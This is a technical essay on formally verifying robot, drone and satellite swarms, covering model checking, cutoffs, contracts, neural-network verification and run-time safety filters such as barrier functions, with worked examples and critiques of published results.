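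For the goal of reaching a particular state, checking against all such errors takes polynomial time. For strategic requirements on agents with partial information, the problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, roughly one step above NP. If the probabilities depend on an unlimited number of unknown parameters, the known upper bounds are much higher. All these bounds are in terms of the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the state explosion remains.

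Treating the messages as independent can be a worse mistake than misjudging p. Suppose a jammer blocks every message at once 10% of the time and otherwise blocks none. Each message still arrives with probability 0.9, but the risk falls from 34% to 10%. Allowing for a small error in p would not reveal this, because the model has the wrong structure.

### Covering every group size

Checking three robots doesn't prove how thirty will behave. No algorithm can determine behaviour at every group size for every rule, but some kinds of rule have a cutoff, a group size beyond which the result of the check no longer changes. For those rules, an engineer can verify a swarm of any size by checking only groups up to the cutoff.

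Suppose, unrealistically, that messages in the corridor arrive the instant an aircraft sends them and that only one aircraft acts at a time, so all records are always correct. Suppose also that three aircraft, X, Y and Z, end up inside together in some run of a large group. If we delete all the other aircraft from that run, X, Y and Z can still do everything they did before, because each entered when its record showed fewer than two inside, and deleting aircraft can only lower that number. A group of exactly three could therefore fail in the same way.

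Checking three aircraft is therefore enough. Their statuses can combine in 3³ = 27 ways, and the search reaches 26 of these, all except the one in which all three aircraft are inside. This means a group of three is safe, and so is every larger group.

If messages can be late, the three-aircraft case again settles every larger case, but with the opposite result. A, B and C can fail, and any larger group can fail in the same way while the extra aircraft wait.

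The argument holds only if every aircraft follows the same rule, the violation involves a fixed number of aircraft, and deleting an aircraft never prevents another from acting. A rule that lets an aircraft enter only after a neighbour has agreed to stand guard would break the last condition. Many progress requirements would also break it, since an aircraft can be stuck because of the ones the engineer wants to delete.

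Some group behaviour appears only once there are enough agents, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), calculate an emergence threshold, a size at and above which every swarm has a given property. This is slightly weaker than a cutoff, which they define as a number of agents that is enough to consider for any requirement on the system. Their robots are identical, have finitely many states, move simultaneously on a finite grid, and respond to which actions their neighbours take but not to how many neighbours take each one. Because of this last assumption, adding more robots makes no difference once there is a robot available to perform each relevant action.

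The procedure keeps the few robots that the property mentions and replaces all the others with the set of states they occupy. It cuts loops short once further repetitions cannot affect the property, then counts how many robots are needed to reproduce the remaining behaviour. Either every swarm of at least that size satisfies the property or none does, so checking one of them is enough.

They applied this to the beta algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot forever, and the threshold was 16. They say a model checker would return "false" for 16 robots, so the swarm does not reliably gather into one stable cluster, but they don't report running the check. It may be harder than they suggest, because even at the 200 states per robot of Dixon and colleagues' simpler model, 16 robots have about 6.6 × 10³⁶ combinations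 of states. The grid is also poorly suited to studying unlimited numbers of robots, because with 26 robots on 25 squares, at least two must share a square.

Voting rules need a different method because they depend on the size of the group. Suppose n aircraft vote on whether to close the corridor, and up to t of them may be faulty or hijacked and tell different neighbours different things. Each honest aircraft accepts an answer once it has at least n − t votes for it. Could one honest aircraft accept "close" while another accepts "open"? Let f be the actual number of faulty aircraft, which is at most t. They can add at most f votes to each side, so each answer needs at least n − t − f honest votes. There are only n − f honest aircraft, and each votes once, so both answers can succeed only if

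2(n − t − f) ≤ n − f

which simplifies to n ≤ 2t + f, and so n ≤ 3t. If fewer than a third of the aircraft can be faulty, n is greater than 3t and the disagreement is impossible at any group size.

The voting rule comes from an example in *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026), which automates the checking of such protocols for all values of n, t and f at once. Real protocols often contain several rounds of voting, and a model of the whole protocol can become too large to check or even understand. The paper's method verifies one round, replaces it with a single step that all participants take together, and then checks the larger protocol. It also checks automatically that the replacement is correct. Adding these joint steps makes the problem undecidable in general, but the procedure always gives an answer when the number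 of joint steps has a fixed limit. The paper's examples are consensus protocols like those used in cloud and blockchain systems, so they cover how a swarm might agree on something, but not how it moves.

### The model and the physical swarm

The main objection to model checking is that a proof about the model may not hold for the real swarm. Dixon and colleagues' results changed with one assumption about timing, even without accounting for wind or a dirty sensor.

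The objection isn't very damaging when the checker reports a failure, because an engineer can replay the counterexample in a simulator or on real robots. If the failure doesn't occur, she has wasted only a few hours. A report that no failure exists is harder to test because it provides no counterexample to replay.

She can make such a report more reliable by building a model that allows everything the real swarm can do, and more. The corridor model lets a message take any length of time or disappear. A safety proof for a better rule in that model would therefore hold for any real radio, however slow, provided the radio never invents or alters a message. The proof would not cover an enemy who forges messages. A permissive model can also produce false alarms. Dixon and colleagues removed theirs by making the robots move in step, so their positive result for two robots may not hold for robots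 that drift slightly out of step.

Another approach is to include the physics in the model. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) object that most swarm models leave out continuous motion, which may produce the group's behaviour. They use hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with quantities that change continuously. In their example, each robot has a clock and flashes a light when the clock reaches a limit. Every flash pushes the other robots' clocks forward until all the robots flash together. Their verification tool showed that up to 280 robots synchronise when it was given each clock's exact starting value. When each clock could start anywhere within a hundredth of a cycle, the tool succeeded with two robots but did not finish with three in the minute allowed. Real robots never start from exact values, so the two-robot result is the relevant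 one. The example also leaves out movement, since its only continuous quantities are the clocks.

Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, kept a discrete model but stated when it should match the software. ROS2 is a widely used framework for robot software, and Timed Rebeca is a modelling language for programs that exchange timed messages. Five robots had to cross a 50 × 50 grid on intersecting paths. One of the conditions is that a robot must take more than two laser scans to cross a grid square, since otherwise the model can miss where it is. With squares 0.255 metres wide and ten scans a second, this limits its speed to 1.275 metres per second. The team then compared the checker's answers with five simulation runs of the software for each configuration:

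| Configuration | Checker's result | States visited | Simulations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with varied speeds, within the limit | No violation | 15,747 to 20,554 | 0 of 15 |
| All robots at 0.9 m/s, slower scans | Collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| All robots at 0.5 m/s, same waiting times | Collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| Mixed speeds, one above the limit | Collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

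The third row is the best argument for model checking here. The robots are slow and within the speed limit, and three of the five simulations ended without a collision, so a tester who ran only one or two simulations could easily have approved the configuration. The robots collide because they move at the same pace and tend to reach the crossings together.

The agreement is less independent than it looks because the team wrote both the model and the software by hand, and adjusted the model until it behaved like the software in selected scenarios. They compared the model with simulations, not physical robots. A central server tracks all the robots' positions, whereas a fully distributed swarm would have no such server. The checker handled ten robots on a larger grid when their paths stayed within a 50 × 50 area, but longer paths or more robots exhausted the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory.

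Even a model that represents the radio and the motion accurately contains only the rule each aircraft is supposed to follow. Someone still has to show that the program each aircraft runs follows that rule.

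## Verifying each agent's decisions and combining the proofs

Most of the code on a pilotless aircraft or a satellite controls continuous quantities such as speed and thrust. The code that decides whether to enter a corridor or abandon a position is much shorter, but it replaces a human pilot's judgement. If the designer keeps this code separate, an engineer can check it directly.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) represents these high-level choices as a program of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the agent's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. A goal is something the agent is trying to achieve. A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. In the corridor example, the goal of crossing could trigger a plan whose condition is a belief that fewer than two aircraft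 are inside, and whose actions are to enter and send the message "inside". A separate software layer turns sensor readings into beliefs, so a drop in fuel pressure becomes the belief "thruster x is broken".

### Checking the choices

The engineer first lists every belief that this layer can produce and every message that other agents can send. A model checker then runs the program and, each time the agent acts, tries every combination of the listed inputs. She doesn't have to model the weather or the orbit, because they affect the agent's decisions only through these inputs. She doesn't need a separate model of the program either, because the checker examines the code the agent will run in operation, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. They add that the agent's beliefs can also help to explain its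 actions.

Some combinations are absurd. When Dennis and colleagues checked a cruise-control agent for a car, the inputs included a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. Absurd cases make the search slower, but they don't weaken the result, and a faulty sensor might really report one. For the car, the team proved

G (accelerate → B safe)

where "B safe" means that the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Whatever inputs arrive, the agent never accelerates without that belief.

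This doesn't prove that the car is safe, because the belief might be false. Loos and colleagues had separately proved that cars avoid collisions if they obey a certain formula for the distance between them. Together, the two proofs show that the car avoids collisions, provided that its sensors are accurate and its software evaluates the formula correctly.

Aircraft C in the corridor would pass the same kind of check, because its belief about how many aircraft were inside was false.

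### Satellites in formation

The main test case was a program for satellites in low Earth orbit, which the team hadn't originally written with verification in mind. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, x, y and z, and each thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch lines if one broke. The satellites had to move into a line or a square. These are some of the results, on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz dual-core processor:

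| Agent and situation | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| One satellite, only thruster x may fail, and switching lines repairs it | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |
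| Leader of four satellites | It eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min |
| Leader, changing formation | Whenever it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

All of these depend on assumptions. The first, for example, assumes that the satellite receives a route when it asks for one, and that following the route leads it to believe it has arrived. Dennis and colleagues write such assumptions into the theorem, where a reader can see them, instead of leaving them implicit in a model of the environment.

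The errors they found are the best evidence for the method. They had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on physical satellite simulators in a laboratory. Model checking still found cases where information changed quickly and the program didn't handle it. A satellite might learn that another thruster was broken after it had already abandoned its manoeuvre, or a thruster might break again just after being repaired. The team added plans for these cases.

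The checks were slow for such small problems. The second check in the table covered fewer than four states a second, because the tool has to execute the agent's program to generate each one. The team wanted to extend the repair result to all three thrusters, but the extra conditions made the problem too large. They left thruster failures, corrupted messages and unknown agents out of the formation checks. The formation also has a leader that assigns every position, so the case is a better example of checking an agent's decisions than of coordination without central control.

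### Combining promises

Assume–guarantee reasoning combines proofs about individual agents. Reinecke and Schupp (2026), in *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction*, trace it to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981 and by Abadi and Lamport in 1993. An engineer gives each agent a contract, which consists of an assumption about what the agent receives and a guarantee about what it does if that assumption holds. The engineer then checks each agent against its contract and shows that the other agents' guarantees satisfy its assumption.

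Dennis and colleagues do this for two rescue robots, a searcher that looks for people under rubble and a lifter that frees them:

1. If the searcher believes it has found a person, it eventually sends the lifter a message.
2. Every message from the searcher eventually reaches the lifter.
3. If the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free.

It follows that if the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. The engineer can check the first and third statements on one robot at a time, so she never has to search their combined states. The second is an assumption about the radio, which she cannot prove by checking either program.

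Although the searcher's guarantee doesn't depend on the lifter's, each aircraft's guarantee in the corridor depends on those of all the others. An argument that relies on such guarantees can fail even though each step in it is true.

Suppose each aircraft is required never to be one of three or more in the corridor. If B, C and D meet this requirement, A must meet it too, because if A were inside with two others, those two would also be violating it. The same reasoning works for B, C and D, so the engineer can prove that each aircraft meets the requirement if the other three do. These four results don't prove that all four aircraft meet it. They rule out one aircraft violating the requirement alone, but not several violating it together, as A, B and C do in the run from the first section. The results would hold even for aircraft that ignored every message and always flew straight in, so they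 can't be evidence that the rule works.

To avoid this mistake, the engineer can reason about one event at a time. She shows that if every promise has been kept so far, no aircraft's next action can break one. If all the promises also hold at the start, there can be no first violation, and so no violation at all. The promise above fails this test because every aircraft had kept it until C entered, which put A and B in violation without either of them doing anything. Each aircraft should therefore promise only what its own actions control.

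Reasoning event by event proves that agents meet safety requirements, but not that they make progress. If A and B each wait for the other to enter first, they never take a forbidden step but also never enter.

### Permits without a dispatcher

The dispatcher in the second section kept the corridor safe by issuing permits. The aircraft can manage without it if two permits exist from the start and pass directly from one aircraft to another, with only one aircraft holding each permit at a time. A starts with permit 1 and B with permit 2. Every aircraft makes three promises:

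1. It is inside only while it holds a permit.
2. It passes a permit to one aircraft only, and gives up its own hold on the permit before sending it.
3. It never creates or copies a permit.

The radio may delay or lose messages, but must never duplicate or invent one.

At the start, each permit is in exactly one place. Entering and leaving don't move it. Sending moves it from an aircraft into a message, and receiving moves it from the message to another aircraft. If the radio loses the message, the permit disappears. No event can put the same permit in two places, so at most two aircraft ever hold one, and therefore

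G (n ≤ 2)

This argument works for any number of aircraft. To apply it, the engineer only has to check that each aircraft's program keeps the three promises for every message it might receive.

Each aircraft now also bases its decisions on something it can observe. It enters because it believes it holds a permit, and this belief is stored in its own memory, where no other aircraft can change it.

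Proving that all four aircraft eventually cross requires more assumptions. Suppose A passes its permit to C after crossing, and B passes its permit to D. If every aircraft with a permit eventually enters, leaves and passes the permit on, and every message eventually arrives, then all four cross. The argument isn't circular, because C depends on A and D depends on B, but A and B don't depend on any other aircraft.

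### Losing a permit

If the radio loses the message that carries permit 1 from A to C, the corridor stays safe but C waits forever. A can resend the message until C replies. To keep the corridor safe, A must number the transfer and address every copy to C, and C must ignore any copy after the first. C then gets its permit as long as one copy eventually arrives.

If C never replies, A could give a replacement permit to another aircraft. But C may have received the original and lost only its ability to answer. Two aircraft would then hold permit 1 and, with the holder of permit 2, three could be inside the corridor at once. If A never issues a replacement, the limit of two holds, but half the corridor's capacity may be lost permanently. A cannot tell from C's silence whether C received the permit, so the designer has to decide in advance whether to risk safety or progress.

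An expiry time makes the choice easier. If permit 1 requires C to leave by 12:30, A can safely issue a replacement after 12:30, whatever happened to the original. Safety then depends on the clocks agreeing and on C being able to leave in time. The second assumption would fail if the aircraft lost power inside the corridor.

### Contracts for robots and swarms

Farrell and colleagues noted that different robots in a team may need different verification methods, and that it wasn't clear how to link the results to the team's behaviour. Contracts are one way to make that link. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2026) applies them to the software modules inside a single robot. The basic rule covers modules connected in a line. If each module's guarantee implies the next module's assumption, then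 a suitable input to the first module eventually produces the last module's guarantee. Further rules handle modules with several inputs or outputs.

Their main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. It has four modules, and the team chose a different method for each:

| Module | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reading the code | It reports only one position at a time |
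| Navigation | 47 simulated journeys | The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average |
| Decision-making agent | Model checking its program | It satisfied the properties the team derived from its contract |
| Radiation sensor | Proof by hand | It classifies readings correctly as green, orange or red |

Using different methods makes sense, but the conclusion about the whole rover is only as reliable as the weakest of them. The team judged that navigation met its contract, based on a tolerance of 25 cm in each direction. That tolerance allows a diagonal error of at most about 35 cm, but the worst journey ended 43 cm from the target. The paper's standard deviation of 4 mm also can't be right, since the best and worst results, 8 cm and 43 cm, imply a standard deviation of at least 3.7 cm. Neither problem undermines the contract rules, but they show that a proof about the system can rest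 on a component that has already exceeded its tolerance once.

Checking the agent also exposed a weak specification. One property required the agent to eventually perform an inspection after reaching a point. The inspection command didn't include the point being inspected, so a program could skip point 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting point 5. The team added a stricter version based on the agent's belief about which points it had inspected.

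Luckcuck and colleagues exclude circular dependencies between contracts and leave them to future work. This limits the method's use for swarms, where agents usually depend on each other's messages.

Circular dependencies are also a problem in Reinecke and Schupp's proposal for components that renegotiate their contracts during operation. In their demonstration, a wind turbine that can't meet its production target sends a controller the range of targets it could meet. The controller can adjust the target itself or request that a household use less power. When the wind speed falls from 7 to 3, the household switches off an appliance and every component's requirements hold again. At a wind speed of 1, the components detect that there is no solution. Such an exchange always ends when the components form a chain, but a request might circulate forever when they form a ring.

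*Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)* (Furbach, Clorius and colleagues, 2026) covers groups whose members do depend on each other. The designer writes a protocol describing how the roles should interact, and software derives from it what each machine should do. Machines record events in local logs and share them when they can. In one example, a transport vehicle in a warehouse requests a part, a forklift delivers it and the vehicle picks it up. The designer can join this warehouse protocol to a separate factory protocol through the vehicle, which has a role in both. The combined protocol can be exponentially larger than the originals, so the method works out which events each machine needs to receive without building the combined protocol.

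The method guarantees that once every event has reached every machine, the machines all agree on which events counted and how these fit the protocol. Until then, they may act on outdated information. For instance, two forklifts might both respond to the same request, and all the machines would later ignore the second delivery. One wasted journey is usually acceptable in a warehouse, but in the corridor, C would still be inside after the machines agreed that its entry didn't count.

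### Agents that learned their decisions

A neural network has no written plan with a condition that an engineer can read. It passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training sets the weights that connect them. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which takes an input x and outputs y = x if x is positive and y = 0 otherwise. If x always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, four constraints describe the unit exactly:

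y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

Here z must be 0 or 1. Setting z to 1 forces y = x, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. The connections between the units are already linear, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. To check that an aircraft never enters when its record shows two or more inside, the engineer constrains the input to such records and the output to "enter". Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the network satisfies the property.

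Suppose an aircraft enters when a single ReLU with input 1.5 − r gives a positive output, where r is the number of aircraft inside, according to its record. If r is between 2 and 3, the input is between −1.5 and −0.5, so the output is always zero and the aircraft stays out. The solver doesn't need z in this case. In a larger network, many units could have inputs that may be positive or negative, and each of these units can double the number of cases.

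*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes how Akintunde and colleagues used this kind of program in 2020 to verify groups of agents. In each agent, a neural network interpreted the surroundings and conventional logic chose the action. The paper also covers tools that translate networks, and programs containing them, into logical formulas for a different kind of solver.

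*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends verification to several neural agents with memory in an uncertain environment. It can handle requirements with no time limit, such as a condition that must always hold. Earlier methods each had at least two of these limits: they covered only one agent, a fixed number of steps, a predictable environment, or networks without memory. The new method first calculates the range of values each quantity could reach over time. These ranges determine whether some of the network units are on or off before the solver runs, so it has fewer cases to check.

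The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends less on its total number of units than on how many remain unsettled, multiplied by the number of agents and steps. If each decision leaves 20 units unsettled, checking one decision by one aircraft involves 20 yes-or-no variables. Checking four aircraft over ten steps involves 800 variables and up to 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can often rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but a network that is easy to check alone may still be impossible to check as part of a team.

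Assume–guarantee reasoning would avoid much of this growth, but it needs contracts. People who write agents' programs usually have some idea of what each agent should be able to rely on. Agents that train together may develop behaviors that work only with each other. For example, C might learn to enter early because B always hesitated during training. Nobody wrote that dependence down, and retraining B could remove the hesitation. The engineer must then guess a guarantee that B meets and C needs, or verify all the networks together. Memory makes both options harder because a network's response to a message can depend on what it received before.

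A designer can avoid relying on such habits for safety. In the corridor, a network could choose when to try to enter and which aircraft gets its permit next, while a few lines of conventional code handle the permits and refuse entry to any aircraft without one. The safety proof covers whatever the network does, as long as the aircraft obeys the refusal. Progress still depends on the network, which might never try to enter.

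## Safety limits enforced while the system runs

In run-time assurance, an unverified planner proposes a command, and a small verified filter tests whether the command is safe. If it isn't, a backup command replaces it. A simple example is code that keeps any aircraft without a permit out of a corridor, whatever its neural network outputs. A run-time monitor, by contrast, may only report a violation.

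The planner can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which didn't need to work out what was wrong with the pilot, then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

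For the same reason, an engineer has to prove much less. She must show that the filter always has a safe command available, that its commands keep the vehicle safe, and that its code computes them correctly and in time. She doesn't have to prove anything about the planner, so the proof gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and she can retrain the planner without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn that she still needs some confidence in the planner. If the planner is bad enough, the filter will overrule it for most of the mission and the vehicle will achieve little.

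The filter also has to act before the vehicle breaks a rule. Suppose an aircraft without a permit is 50 metres from the corridor, flying towards it at 20 m/s, and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs 80 metres to stop, so it will enter the corridor even if it brakes immediately. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the vehicle can keep obeying the limit from then on. This usually requires a backup manoeuvre that the vehicle can continue indefinitely. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

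### Braking distance as a safety limit

For two vehicles that can brake, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, express the limit as a barrier function, a quantity that must never fall below zero:

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − v

Here d is the current distance between the vehicles, D is the minimum distance allowed, and a₁ and a₂ are each vehicle's maximum braking deceleration. The closing speed v is the rate at which d is shrinking, so sideways motion doesn't count towards it.

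The formula comes from braking distances. If both vehicles brake fully, the closing speed falls by a₁ + a₂ every second, and the vehicles move v²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) closer before it reaches zero. That distance must be at most d − D, and rearranging gives h ≥ 0.

Suppose two aircraft are 30 metres apart, must stay at least 10 metres apart, and can each brake at 2.5 m/s². They are closing at 12 m/s:

| Who brakes | Highest safe closing speed | Closest approach from 12 m/s |
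|---|---|---|
| Both | 14.1 m/s | 15.6 m |
| One, while the other holds its velocity | 10 m/s | 1.2 m |

A closing speed of 12 m/s is therefore safe only if the neighbour cooperates.

To stop h from reaching zero too quickly, the filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, and when it is zero it may not fall at all, which at that point means full braking. In the example h is 2.1, and it would fall by 4.2 per second if neither aircraft changed speed. With γ = 0.5 the rule allows a fall of 4.9, so both may carry on. With γ = 0.1 it allows only 1.0, so they must already be braking by a combined 3.3 m/s². Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner asked for.

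### Sharing the braking

A central computer could choose every vehicle's command at once. In the distributed version, each vehicle takes responsibility for part of the safety condition in proportion to how hard it can brake, so two identical aircraft take half each. If both meet their share, the pair satisfies the original condition. This is an assume–guarantee contract, so each vehicle's safety depends on its neighbour's filter working correctly.

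Distributing the filter makes the computation much faster. In Wang and colleagues' timings for 100 robots, each update took 238 milliseconds with the central version and 8 milliseconds with the distributed one, because the central computer calculates all 100 commands together, while each robot calculates only its own. But the distributed filters intervened earlier, and in a simulation with 20 robots the group took longer to finish. The team also ran the distributed version on eight wheeled robots that had to swap places across a crowded floor, and all arrived without a collision. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that uses such filters to let remote users run their own programs on its robots. The filters change a user's commands only when a collision is imminent.

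Some neighbours will not do their share of the braking. For obstacles that don't react, Wang and colleagues use a one-sided formula that counts only the robot's own braking. It assumes that the obstacle keeps a constant velocity, but an enemy drone might speed up. Treating every neighbour as an obstacle would be more cautious, but it would cut the permitted closing speed in the example from 14.1 to 10 m/s. In mixed teams, a robot also may not have data on its neighbours' braking limits. In an earlier paper, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) have each robot estimate these limits from local measurements.

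Stale positions are as dangerous as uncooperative neighbours. If the 30-metre figure in the example is half a second old, aircraft closing at 12 m/s are now only 24 metres apart. The highest safe closing speed at that distance is 11.8 m/s, but the filter would still approve 12 m/s because its limit at 30 metres is 14.1 m/s. The designer can subtract the distance that the aircraft may have closed during the delay, which lowers the limit at a reported 30 metres to 11.9 m/s. This works only if she has a reliable upper bound on the delay.

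### Exchanging the regions agents can reach

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a different method outdoors on small drones with cheap radios. Such tests are rare. Of the 330 recent papers they surveyed on robot swarms and multi-robot systems, only 8% included outdoor experiments, and about 1% included experiments with more than three drones.

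Every half second, each drone computes a box containing the positions and velocities it could have over the next four seconds, allowing for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 m/s in velocity. It broadcasts the box with a time stamp. A drone that receives another's box checks whether the box has expired and whether it overlaps with its own. If the boxes overlap, the drone stops and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. Splitting the four seconds into shorter steps gives a tighter box and fewer false alarms, but takes longer to compute.

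The whole check took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500. The program had 5 milliseconds to compute each box, but at first it sometimes took 16 because it started another round of refinement whenever any time was left. After the team made it predict how long the next round would take, the worst case fell to 5.3 milliseconds.

The drones flew in groups of up to eight, each with a Raspberry Pi computer. To force a collision, the ground station ordered all of them to the same point at the same altitude. The software detected all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and the drones avoided every collision. The paper also gives 140 as the total number of individual drone flights, so it seems to count each drone's response separately, even though responses to the same order aren't independent tests.

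The radios lost about 40% of the messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes that losses are independent, but a jammer or a hill can block all five. The messages also have to arrive in time. The paper's formula for the interval between broadcasts adds the radio delay to the four-second horizon. It should subtract the delay, because a late message leaves less time to react. In the later flights, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds. If every message were that slow, only three could arrive before the collision, and the chance of receiving at least one would be 94%, with little time left to brake.

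The method also lets a drone carry on when it receives no box, because the drone then has nothing to compare with its own. The designer could make drones stop when they receive nothing, but with these radios they would stop often. If each of the eight drones stopped whenever the last five messages from any one neighbour were missing, it would be stopped about 7% of the time, even if losses were independent.

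The paper gives a theoretical ceiling of 3,968 drones. Every half second, a drone must compute its own box and then check one from each of the others, and the ceiling is the number of checks that fit, counting only computing time. With the slowest times reported for the first flights, the same formula gives about 3,400 drones, and with those for the later flights it gives about 630. The radio network is a more important limit, and Phillips and colleagues say it would fail long before the processors did. Eight drones sent only 16 messages a second between them and still lost 40%, whereas 3,968 would send nearly 8,000. The largest swarm demonstrated had eight drones.

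### Spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft

*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023), supported by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared central and distributed filters directly, though only in simulation. It modelled five 12-kilogram satellites inspecting a passive sixth. The filters used the same braking formula to prevent collisions. They also had to keep each inspector within a kilometre of its target, limit its speed, keep its sensor pointed away from the Sun, and ensure it would drift clear for 500 seconds if its thrusters failed.

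Each distributed filter had the exact position and velocity of every inspector, but not the commands that the others were about to carry out. The central filter had both. The team ran each version from the same 2,000 starting conditions:

| Filter | Runs that met every limit |
|---|---|
| Central | 100% |
| Distributed | 90.95% |
| Distributed, without the limit on pointing at another inspector | 100% |

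All the failures involved one limit, which required that an inspector turning its sensor towards another inspector must not also point it at the Sun. The formula for this limit assumes that each satellite can use its full acceleration to obey the limit. A satellite that is also avoiding something else may not have its full acceleration available, and the others cannot allow for this because they don't have its commands. As in the corridor, each agent relies on something about the others that it cannot observe, even though there is no radio delay here.

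The central filter's perfect score is limited evidence of its safety. If the 2,000 runs were a fair random sample, its failure rate could still be about 0.15%. The planner also issued no commands during these runs, so they tested whether the filters could keep drifting satellites within the limits, not whether they could do so when a planner gave dangerous commands. Dunlap and colleagues also tested both versions with an aggressive planner, and the filters held every limit, but the team reports only one such simulation for each version.

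The fuel limit needed a different design because a filter that fires thrusters to keep a satellite safe can't also stop it from using fuel. The team had the filter predict fuel use and hand control to a backup before the satellite reaches its fuel limit. The backup steers the satellite into an orbit around the target where it needs no thrust, and keeps control until a preset release condition holds. This worked in a simulation with one inspecting satellite. The orbit keeps the satellite clear of the target but doesn't ensure that it meets all the other limits.

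A ground robot caught between two neighbours may also have no command that satisfies both barriers. Wang and colleagues have the robot brake to a halt, and use a stricter barrier that always leaves it room to do so. In a simulation of two robots, the stricter barrier overrode the planner for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary one. The calculation behind the stricter barrier assumes that both robots in a pair start braking at the same time. A fixed-wing aircraft couldn't use this method because it can't stop in flight, and would need a clear circle to fly instead.

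### Safe but stuck

A barrier proves G (h ≥ 0), but it doesn't prove that any vehicle eventually arrives. Suppose two hovering drones meet head-on and each planner commands its drone to fly straight ahead. For each drone, the safe command closest to the planner's is to stay put, so both hover there forever, which engineers call deadlock.

Deadlock can occur even when the safety filter works as designed. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, show that it occurs at the edge of the safe region, where the pull of each robot's goal exactly balances the push of the limits around it. The analysis grows roughly exponentially harder with the number of robots. Their method for breaking deadlocks worked in simulations of two and three robots and in an experiment with real robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*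 (2022) identifies starting positions, goals and controller settings that always end in deadlock, so designers can at least avoid those.

Wang and colleagues use a rule borrowed from traffic to get blocked robots moving again. If a robot has stopped although its planner has commanded it to move, it shifts its command to the left. Because all the robots shift the same way, they circle around each other instead of blocking each other again. The rule can't help a robot whose neighbours leave it no room to move, and livelock, where robots keep moving but never reach their goals, is still possible.

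The designer can also build priorities into the filter. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) specifies how readily each robot yields to each of the others and derives conditions under which deadlock cannot occur. The controller may overstep its barrier by a bounded amount, so the method uses a larger safety margin to compensate. Heavier penalties cannot eliminate the overstep entirely because the robots' braking is limited. The paper tests the method only in simulation, including cases where robots fail.

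### Requirements that no distance formula expresses

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety limit as an inequality on the system's state, such as a wingman staying at least 30 metres from its leader. Some military rules fit this form. A filter that enforces them can keep an aircraft out of an area, or stop it from firing a weapon unless it holds a valid authorisation. Withholding fire is also a simple backup action, at least until the weapon has left the aircraft.

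The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and on people who have surrendered, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor directly measures whether a person is a civilian or has surrendered, or whether the harm would be excessive. A designer could require a classifier to be 95% confident that an object is a tank before the system fires, and a filter would then reliably block every shot below that threshold. But a proof that the filter works would cover only the classifier's score, so an object that passes could still be a school bus.

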